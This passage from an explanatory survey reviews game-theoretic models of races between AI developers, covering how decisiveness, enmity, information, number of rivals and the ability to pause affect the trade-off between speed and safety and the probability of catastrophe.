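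Reinganum replied in 1983 that an incumbent may be reluctant to replace its own profits. If the discovery is so radical that the winner takes the whole market, both firms stand to win the same prize. But the incumbent earns its existing profit until somebody succeeds, so hurrying ends that income sooner. It therefore does less research than the challenger and is less likely to win, though the difference can be small. In the earlier example with costs paid as the race runs, if the incumbent already earns half the profit that the discovery would bring, the challenger wins only 51 percent of the time. Reinganum attributed the disagreement to uncertainty, which Gilbert and Newbery had left out, but Vickers argues that much of it comes from who moves first.

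Vickers also studied a sequence of races in which each winner gets the best technology so far. Suppose one firm is a generation ahead. If it wins the next race, the firms will be two generations apart. If the follower wins, it will be one generation ahead. In the last race of the sequence, the incentives are

leader's gain from winning = profit when two ahead − profit when one behind

follower's gain from winning = profit when one ahead − profit when two behind

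Rearranging these shows that the leader will pay more than the follower exactly when the firms' joint profits are higher with a two-generation gap between them than with a one-generation gap. This depends on how they compete for customers. Under fierce price competition, firms with similar products earn almost nothing, so the leader has more to gain from pulling away, wins every race and can end up dominant. If competition is softer and improvements are modest, joint profits can be higher when the firms are close, and the lead then changes hands.

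Learning can also widen a lead. On a learning curve, a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, so the firm that has sold more can charge less, sell more and learn faster. AI that speeds up AI research could have a similar effect. Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, assume that innovation costs a follower more the farther behind it is, and find that leaders then innovate to increase their advantage. Some knowledge becomes outdated or leaves with employees, which works against a widening lead. Doraszelski's model allows for such losses.

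### What a larger prize changes, and what the models leave out

Raising the prize makes only some races fiercer. In the example with hidden steps, when the prize doubles from 100 to 200, level firms take two steps per period from as far as sixteen steps out, instead of eight. When the leader has five steps left and the follower has six, the leader takes two steps per period 84 percent of the time, up from 54 percent. But when the leader is two steps ahead, the follower still quits and the leader still takes one step per period.

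A steep prize can make firms compete hard when they are close and compete little when one is far ahead. Competition is less likely to fade in a lopsided race if the payoff is convex but not winner-take-all. A leader can preempt its rival only when the prize is too small to support two firms, and a follower that can still earn a good profit in second place has a reason to continue.

The quiet that follows a small lead may be misleading, however. Like the contests in the previous section, these races include no choice of safety, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that they also lack a hazard of disaster shared by all firms. The example with hidden steps suggests how much this matters if a firm could move one step forward by skipping safety work, at the risk of a catastrophe that would leave it with nothing. If both firms had six steps left, either would accept a probability of catastrophe of up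 to 81 percent, because the step would raise the value of its position from 14 to 73. A firm one step ahead would accept only about 9 percent, while the firm behind would accept almost any risk, since its position is worth nothing. The result for the follower is extreme, and Fudenberg and colleagues caution that its position would have some value if discovery were uncertain enough and the monitoring lag long enough. Still, a follower that would leave a patent race might stay in an AI race and take such risks if it could trade safety for speed.

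## One-shot models in which developers trade safety for speed

Contest and patent-race models leave out safety, but several models of AI races include the trade-off between safety and speed. In those described here, each developer makes one choice for the whole race, such as how careful to be or how to divide its computing power.

### A race that the highest score wins

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

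Every team receives 0 if there is a disaster. If the AI works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the difference between the winner's and losers' payoffs when the AI works, like the gap between the two prizes in a Lazear-Rosen tournament.

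Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win and receive (1 − e)s on average. Or the follower can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it just under s − Δ. It lets the leader win only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so in equilibrium

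leader's safety = Δ/e

or complete safety if the lead is larger than *e*.

With an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the lead is 0.2. The leader's safety is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75 percent. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would give it no higher payoff. In equilibrium the follower's safety is 0.05, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions. If the lead were 0.4, the probability of disaster would be 50 percent, and with a lead of 0.8 or more there would be no risk. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

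If the teams are equally capable, the leader's formula gives a safety of zero, and disaster is certain for any positive enmity. Whenever both teams have the same positive level of safety, either one can give up a little of it and win for certain instead of half the time. This barely raises the risk of disaster, so both teams keep cutting safety until none is left. The result depends on the winner-take-all prize that Armstrong and colleagues assume, so their model cannot show whether a less steep prize would be as dangerous.

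The teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole range of capability. When µ is larger, capability matters more and skimping on safety gains less. For an enmity of 0.8, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Range of capability µ | Teams | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
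|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column. When all capabilities are known, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five, so the leader has less room for precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can also make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If µ is 10, the probability of disaster falls from 1.1 percent with two teams to 0.2 percent with five.

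The race is safest when the teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε then raises its chance of winning by only ε/µ, because so small a cut matters only if the team would otherwise have narrowly lost, which is rare. Ignorance therefore weakens the incentive to cut safety, much as luck in a tournament weakens the incentive to try harder. If the teams know that the race is close, each can see that a small cut would decide it.

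When teams that know their own capability also learn their rivals', the effect on risk depends on µ. The table shows that with two teams, this knowledge lowers the risk a little when µ is 1 and raises it when µ is 2. A race between teams that know only their own capability is dangerous when all of them are weak, which becomes rare as µ grows. If they know everyone's capability, the race is dangerous whenever the two most capable teams are close, which stays fairly common. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread does harm.

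### When a small lead only improves the odds

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps these payoffs but lets luck affect who wins. Its players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the gap in performance sets the odds of winning through Hirshleifer's difference form, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

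If the two players are level and know it, their equilibrium safety is easy to work out. A player that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the player also wins half the time anyway, and its technology is then less safe by ε, so the cut costs it ε/2. Gain and cost are equal when

s = 2/(m × e)

With an enmity of 0.8, both players choose complete safety as long as *m* is at most 2.5. At *m* = 5 their safety is 0.5. Safety approaches zero, and disaster between evenly matched rivals approaches certainty, only as *m* grows without limit.

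The same calculation for unequal players gives these probabilities of disaster, again with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities that both players know:

| Decisiveness *m* | Players level | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| 10 | 75% | 70% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 78% | 37% |
| Winner-take-all | 100% | 75% | 25% |

When developers are evenly matched, a more decisive race is always more dangerous. When one has a clear lead, the danger first rises with decisiveness (*m*) and then falls. At a moderate *m*, the follower can still hope to win by luck, so it takes risks and sometimes wins with an unsafe technology. At a very high *m*, it has no such hope, and the leader can take precautions and still expect to win. This is one reason Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude only that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

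Decisiveness also determines what happens when players who know their own capability learn their rival's. They may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of their paper, puts the threshold at an *m* of about 6 for one set of parameter values. Below that threshold, luck matters more, so cutting corners helps less, and players who know they are far apart quickly become more careful. Players who don't know where their rival stands can't be sure the race is already won or lost, so they keep taking risks.

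The published paper discusses the Manhattan Project as one of its historical cases. American fears about Germany's progress helped put speed ahead of caution, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information would have shown that the United States was far ahead.

These results make it important to know how decisive an AI race is. Emery and colleagues suggest that this depends on where progress comes from. If developers improve their models mainly by adding computing power to known methods, the developer with the most resources will probably win. If progress requires a new algorithm, a weaker developer may find it first. On this view, a breakthrough that opened up many new lines of research would make the race less decisive and probably safer, at least until one line proved best.

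The models so far also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters. This is because each player relies partly on the other's precautions, and the loser is often a weak player that has cut safety to stay in contention. In the draft's version, overall safety is a weighted average of the two players' safety levels. If both count equally and enmity is 0.8, evenly matched players choose only 60 percent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's safety counted. At m = 5, this raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 70 percent. Counting the loser's safety probably fits frontier AI better, since several developers have similar models in use at the same time.

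### Racing at a loss

If a loser's carelessness can hurt everyone, the number of developers should matter. But the models disagree about its effect. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two rivals are the most dangerous number. Each of *N* players decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the players' strengths enter a Tullock contest with decisiveness α. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A catastrophe costs every player 1, and winning is worth π. When danger rises in proportion to looseness, the safest equilibrium has a probability of catastrophe of

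P = 1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

Suppose winning is worth 0.1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 1 for each player. With a decisiveness of 3, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7 percent for two players and 4.5 percent for five. With a decisiveness of 30, it is 42 percent for two and 32 percent for five. At the higher decisiveness, two players lose an average of 0.39 each, whereas with hardly any risk they would gain an average of 0.05. Polborn also proves that beyond some level of decisiveness players exercise no restraint, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe.

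More rivals reduce the danger in this model because relaxing safety slightly is less likely to put a developer ahead of all of them, while a developer that triggers a catastrophe still suffers the full harm. This result requires that the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. It also depends on the assumption that the most reckless developer alone determines the danger, so an additional developer adds no risk of its own.

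Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, reach the opposite result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry shifts towards speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, though they still race. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on the probability of catastrophe changes sign at this critical number.

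A simplified race with invented numbers shows how both results can arise. As in the model of Lee and Wilde, a firm's chance of succeeding in any short period is proportional to what it spends on speed. The probability that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals *a*, the share of its resources that it spends on speed instead of safety. Winning safely is worth 100, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. A firm that spent everything on speed would reach AGI at a rate of 10 percent a year, which is also the discount rate. Each firm then raises its speed until

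100 − 400a = value of still being in the race

The left side is what a little more speed brings, namely the expected value of winning, 100 − 200a, minus the 200a that the firm loses because its own AGI becomes less safe. All firms have the same resources, and the number of firms does not change what each one has:

| Firms | Probability that AGI causes a catastrophe | Average value of AGI to each firm when it arrives | Probability of catastrophe with ten times the resources |
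|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 14 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −12 | 28% |

The critical number of firms in this example is three. With two firms, AGI is worth having on average. More resources bring it sooner, which raises the value of still being in the race and gives each firm less reason to hurry past its rival. With five firms, AGI is a loss on average. Bringing it sooner leaves the firms worse off, so each has more to gain from winning and moves resources from safety to speed. The effects are small, but they go in the directions that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

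The five firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by leaving the race. A firm that stays in loses about 7 on average. If it left and the other four carried on as before, it would lose about 14, because it would face most of the same danger with no chance of the prize. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

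*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the timing of a race. Economists usually expect investors to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. But if a catastrophe would strike both rivals whoever caused it, the danger does not affect whether either prefers to move first or second, so the fear of being second decides when they move. This is fully true only if a rival's AI would be just as dangerous as one's own. A developer that believes its own haste adds to the total danger still has some reason to slow down.

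### The price of one more month

Gan measures how strong that reason has to be. Each of *N* developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed until it has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developer *n* gets there after Tₙ months. If no catastrophe has occurred, every developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. The probability that developer *n* wins it is

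pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + …)

where the sum includes every developer. This is the difference-form contest with arrival dates in place of efforts, and κ is its decisiveness per month of lead. A developer's payoff is the probability that the industry survives, times e^(−rTₙ) for discounting at a monthly rate *r*, times Πpₙ + B.

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard when all developers slow down together. Gan calls this the value of a month. When the developers are level, one that delays alone weighs three things:

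- The hazard falls by only V/N, because the developer's own research causes one Nth of it.
- The whole payoff arrives a month later, which costs *r*.
- The developer's chance of winning the prize falls, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).

The developer stops slowing down when the benefit V/N equals the sum of the two costs. Multiplying by *N* gives the equilibrium condition

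V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right side is the threshold that the value of a month must reach before a developer accepts further delay. If the developers followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the threshold would be *r*, because they would count the hazard in full and could ignore the prize, which one of them wins whatever the speed. Under racing, the hazard externality raises the threshold by (N − 1)r and business stealing raises it by κ(N − 1)π.

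Gan applies the condition to three developers with a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 7.5 percent a month and a prize worth half of the industry's value. The racing hurdle is then about 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest and 0.75 from discounting and the hazard externality. The hurdle would be 0.75 percent without the contest and 0.25 percent under a common rule.

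To turn hurdles into speeds, Gan uses the full-speed scenario described earlier. Its 18 months and 75 percent probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adds that developers at full speed put half of their computing power into capability research, and that computing power doubles every six months. The results are:

| Regime | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Months to completion | Probability of catastrophe |
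|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule cuts the research share by a factor of about 800, but the work takes less than four times as long because computing power keeps doubling however slowly the developers go. After 69 months there is about 2,900 times as much computing power, so even a tiny share supports a great deal of research. The long, safe path therefore assumes that investors would keep paying for chips at the same pace while the industry used almost none of them for research. If the common rule may delay completion by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

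Delay also helps only because developers learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, developers in Gan's scenario would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Better safety research makes the race safer but also faster. If safety research produced knowledge 25 percent faster, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Racing developers would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent.

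Adding developers raises the probability of catastrophe, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. With two developers, the hurdle is 5 percent a month, they spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the hurdle is 10.6 percent, they spend the maximum of 95 percent on research, and the probability is 81 percent. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers, so each additional developer makes the others responsible for a smaller part of it. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard, an extra rival may make the others slow down a little, though the total danger still rises in the cases Gan computed.

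Raising decisiveness increases the probability of catastrophe much more at low levels than at high ones. The probability rises from 12 percent when speed has no influence on who wins to 49 percent at half the baseline decisiveness, but doubling decisiveness from the baseline only raises it from 75 to 81 percent. At half the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only about 1.6, and a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 44 percent chance of the prize instead of 33 percent. In this scenario, the race can be dangerous even when it is far from winner-take-all, provided that the prize is large and the developers share the hazard.

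### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Gan fitted κ to the scenario and did not measure it in any market. In the scenario, developers at full speed spend half of their computing power on research, and a month at that pace is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, so Gan chose the κ that supplies the rest. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle, or 94 percent, but this share follows almost entirely from the assumed speed. Gan acknowledges that changing the size of the prize and refitting κ cannot test the share.

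The assumed speed also determines only the product of κ and π, so a large prize with modest decisiveness fits as well as a small prize with high decisiveness. Even if the scenario were accurate, it could not show how steep the prize is.

The contest's share of the difference in risk depends less on the assumed speed, but it changes with the order in which Gan removes the two causes, which are the contest and developers' failure to count all the hazard they cause. The probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the difference. If developers first start to count all the hazard they cause, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the difference. The contest's share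 averages 65 percent across the two orders.

The order matters because the causes multiply each other, so it makes little sense to ask which one is responsible for most of the danger. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it causes gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times the relative weight. The hurdle therefore falls from 8.3 to 2.75 percent when the developer counts the whole hazard. The contest or the externality alone leads to a research share of at most 3.1 percent, while the two together produce a race at 50 percent.

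In a less dangerous scenario, where Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the value of a month at that pace is only 1.7 percent. The contest's share of the difference in risk is then 69 percent if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if last and 44 percent on average. The equilibrium condition also implies a much smaller κ, about 1 percent a month, so a year's head start would multiply a developer's odds by 1.1 instead of 2.5. Customers and competition are the same in both scenarios, so the difference in κ cannot be evidence about the market.

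The model cannot be fitted if the probability of catastrophe under full-speed development is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push developers beyond a 50 percent research share, and no prize is needed to explain a race. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes. Those estimates should probably be lower than the figure the model requires, since they do not assume full-speed development. Still, someone who thinks the danger is that small has little reason to attribute the speed of development to a steep prize. The fit also fails if the final stretch takes less than about 13 months, and the published forecasts Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months. With κ at its baseline value, developers race at the 95 percent limit when the stretch takes 9 or 12 months.

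Only the direction of the effect holds up under these tests. If developers share the hazard and the value of a month rises with speed, a more decisive contest makes them go faster than they would jointly choose. The size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

None of these models includes a payoff that accelerates with a developer's own capability, which is the original meaning of convex returns. Gan's condition can be used to estimate the effect of such a payoff. If each month gained raised everything a developer stood to earn by 2 percent, whatever its rivals did, the 2 percent would act like an increase in the discount rate. The racing hurdle would rise from 8.3 to 14.3 percent a month. Unlike business stealing, the payoff would also raise the hurdle under a common rule, from 0.25 to 2.25 percent. Judging by the other hurdles in Gan's scenario, developers under that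 rule would jointly choose a probability of catastrophe between 12 and 33 percent instead of 6 percent.

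## Models in which developers can race, pause and respond

Real developers, unlike the players in one-shot models, can slow down for a few months, watch whether anyone follows, and speed up again if nobody does. This could make restraint easier, because a developer that resumes racing can expect its rivals to respond.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, disaster occurs at hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing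 means developing at speed *g* so that capability stays exactly at the threshold.

Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Here α measures how fast profit accelerates with a firm's own capability, and β measures business stealing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, which means that both firms earn more when they advance together.

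When both firms race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. When both pace, it grows at g(α − β), and there is no hazard. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and firms discount the future at a rate *r*, each dollar of current profit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) if both race forever

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

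The left side is the hazard that comes with racing, and the right side is the extra profit growth that racing brings. This comparison also determines whether pacing can be an equilibrium. No rival can develop faster than speed 1, so a firm that always races earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does. If the joint-racing payoff exceeds the payoff from pacing, no threat or promise can keep the firm pacing.

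A higher cutoff determines whether racing can be an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is ahead and expects its rival to race regardless. If it slows from speed 1 to speed *g*, its rival's progress is the same as before, so the leader gives up the full (1 − g)α of its own profit growth. In return it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. It keeps racing as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

Racing at every position is an equilibrium only when the hazard is below the higher cutoff, and permanent pacing is an equilibrium only when the hazard is above the lower one. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to a weighted average of the hazard over the race, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

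### What happens when profit accelerates faster

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The table keeps the last three numbers, treats the hazard as constant, and varies α and β:

| α | β | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | Pacing |
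| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Pacing or racing |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Racing |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Pacing or racing |

The model's unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, the hazard is 9 percent a year and the discount rate is 30 percent. With α at 2 and β at 1, profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race and by 5 percent when both pace. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth but brings a 9 percent hazard, so pacing can be an equilibrium. With α at 3, profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race and by 10 percent when both pace. The extra 10 points outweigh the same hazard, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

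In this model, convex returns can undo restraint once profit accelerates fast enough relative to the hazard. The outcome differs from a prisoner's dilemma because, in the third row, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. So even a cartel of the two firms would not choose to pace. Restraint would have to come from somebody who counts harm to people outside the firms, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out of the firms' payoffs.

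The result rules out permanent pacing but not every form of partial restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms start level on the threshold and also discount the future heavily enough, constant racing is the only outcome. In the third row, that would require a discount rate above 4.1 instead of 3.

### Why a steep prize is less damaging here

The last two rows show the effect of business stealing. Raising β from 1 to 2 while α stays at 3 lowers the first cutoff from 1.0 to 0.5, and pacing becomes possible again. When each firm's progress takes more from the other, a joint race is worth less to both, so both gain more by avoiding it. The higher cutoff does not move, because a firm whose rival races regardless loses business to it whether or not the firm slows down.

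A steeper prize usually raises α and β together, since a small lead then gains more for the firm that has it and costs its rival more. Suppose each firm earns a share of a prize, the prize grows at a rate *b* with the firm's own capability, and the share follows Hirshleifer's difference form with decisiveness *k*. When the firms are nearly level, this gives approximately

α = b + k/2 and β = k/2

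so α − β equals *b*. The second row of the table then corresponds to *b* = 1 and *k* = 2. Doubling *b* gives the third row, where pacing fails. Doubling *k* instead gives the fourth row, where pacing survives but the range of hazards at which racing is also an equilibrium becomes wider.

On this reading, accelerating profit eliminates the equilibrium in which developers show restraint, while a steep prize preserves it but makes a race easier to fall into. In Gan's model, by contrast, a more decisive prize always makes developers go faster, because rivals cannot respond when one of them speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see at once when a rival speeds up and can match it before it gains a useful lead. This protection against racing weakens if rivals notice only months later.

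### When expectations decide

Between the cutoffs, the race is unstable in the way a stag hunt is. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm on the safety threshold is 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If it races immediately, each dollar of its current profit is worth 0.345. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then race, the value is 0.340. If both then pace instead, the paper's formulas give 0.370. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

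Firms can also become unwilling to pause if they let capability get too far ahead of safety. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level with each other and above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but only if the wait is short. In the example with a constant hazard, the longest wait they would accept is 0.12 units of time, or about 15 months if a unit is ten years. If both firms raced for that long, safety would need the same amount of time to catch up, and both would then rather race forever.

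Even a hazard above the higher cutoff may not stop firms from racing. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm's technology, so if two firms are equally capable and one races, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone. Each may therefore keep racing because the other does. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this case by requiring a strategy to be a best response from every position, including those where one firm is clearly ahead and would slow down. That requirement is reasonable for firms that think through every contingency, but two equally capable developers that each expect the other to race could still keep racing.

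### What changes when returns fade or a pause is final

The formula for profit assumes that percentage gains never shrink, which makes pacing look very hard to sustain in a fast-growing industry. If profits doubled every year when both firms raced, and g were 0.5, the hazard would have to exceed 35 percent a year for pacing to hold. The model would also require a discount rate above 69 percent a year. No company's profits can double every year forever, and a temporary boom gives less reason to race than a permanent one.

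Fudenberg and Koh extend the result to other profit functions, as long as percentage gains stay above some minimum. If the hazard has a low enough ceiling, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing at every level of capability from the starting level up. A later stretch of unusually high returns can therefore rule out permanent pacing, even if returns are modest today.

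Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* allows percentage gains to shrink. In one example, two firms' technology lowers their production costs. Profit keeps rising as costs fall, but by ever smaller percentages. At a constant hazard of 0.5, the firms stop at between 0.51 and 0.59 units of development. A larger market makes them stop sooner, because they already earn good margins and a further cost reduction adds proportionally less.

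A steep prize has a worse effect in this companion model than in the first, because a firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* cannot restart if its rival continues. Both firms are therefore sure to stop only when a firm left alone in the race would also want to stop. In an example where the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises over time, the race can last at most 1.0 units of time if the firms always split the prize evenly, 3.5 with a decisiveness of 1, and 4.7 with a decisiveness of 2.

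With a constant α of 2, a β of 1 and a constant hazard of 1.5, for example, the firms face a true prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off stopping together but each would continue if the other stopped. The model with reversible pauses probably describes AI developers better, since they can resume training, unless pausing would make them permanently lose staff, chips or investors.

Both models take safety progress as given. In the third row of the table, pacing would become possible again if *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.55, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 0.7. But the firms cannot bring this about, because they cannot spend on safety and the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do. If the threshold instead depended on their own safety work, competition might slow its rise. Faster safety progress also does not always eliminate racing. Fudenberg and Koh find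 that if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much darker conclusion with a different kind of response. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. Let *p* be the probability that the AGI is safe, *V* its value, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the loss to each player from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

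leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: −(1 − p)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so a player prefers leading to following whenever V is above I/p, however large D is. But a leader gains on average only when V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

With invented values of *p* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 200, a player prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds 62.5. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". At *V* = 40, for example, the leader loses 18 on average and the follower loses 40, so each player would race to lead despite the expected loss. Doubling *D* raises the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

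The argument assumes that somebody is about to deploy. At V = 40, two players who both wait lose nothing. If a player expected its rival to keep waiting, it would prefer to wait too, because deploying would lower its payoff by 18. Once waiting together is an option, the suicide region resembles Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, with one equilibrium in which both hold back and another in which both rush. The paper treats the opponent's acceleration as the default because it studies a race already under way, but the payoffs alone do not establish that a player should expect its opponent to accelerate.

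Different beliefs about safety can remove the option of waiting together. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 200, going first would spare it an average loss of 10 from its rival's lower safety, which equals the cost of deployment. If it believed that one of them would deploy, it would then rather go first as long as the AGI had any value to it. A larger D would strengthen this reason to hurry, and both developers have it if each considers itself the safer one.

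### When a moratorium serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, states can show restraint without responding to a rival's behaviour. Two states each choose once between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. The winner's advantage *W* is the difference in value between winning and losing safely, like enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Unlike in that model, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.

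The paper's formulas give these limits on *C* for states with equal capability:

| Conditions | Racing is the only equilibrium below | Pausing is the only equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, and a racer beats a pausing equal 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, same odds | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, and a racer beats a pausing equal 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two limits, racing and pausing are both equilibria. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or technological uncertainty is greater.

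A clear lead makes restraint less likely when a catastrophe is moderately bad and more likely when it is very bad. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other conditions as in the first row. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause, whereas equal states could still end up racing at any *C* below 8.9.

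The results are optimistic partly because the model allows only two levels of safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, equal teams cut safety to nothing because each can win by being very slightly less careful. Here a state cannot race without accepting the full 15 percent risk, so even if the less careful of two equal states always won, both could keep pausing once *C* exceeded 2.3. If a state could get ahead by accepting a risk of just 1 percent, *C* would have to exceed 49. In the first row, where luck also affects who wins, the same change raises the limit only from 1.6 to 3.8. Still, a moratorium is easier to sustain if the smallest violation that would put a state ahead is large and dangerous.

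### Laggards that gamble

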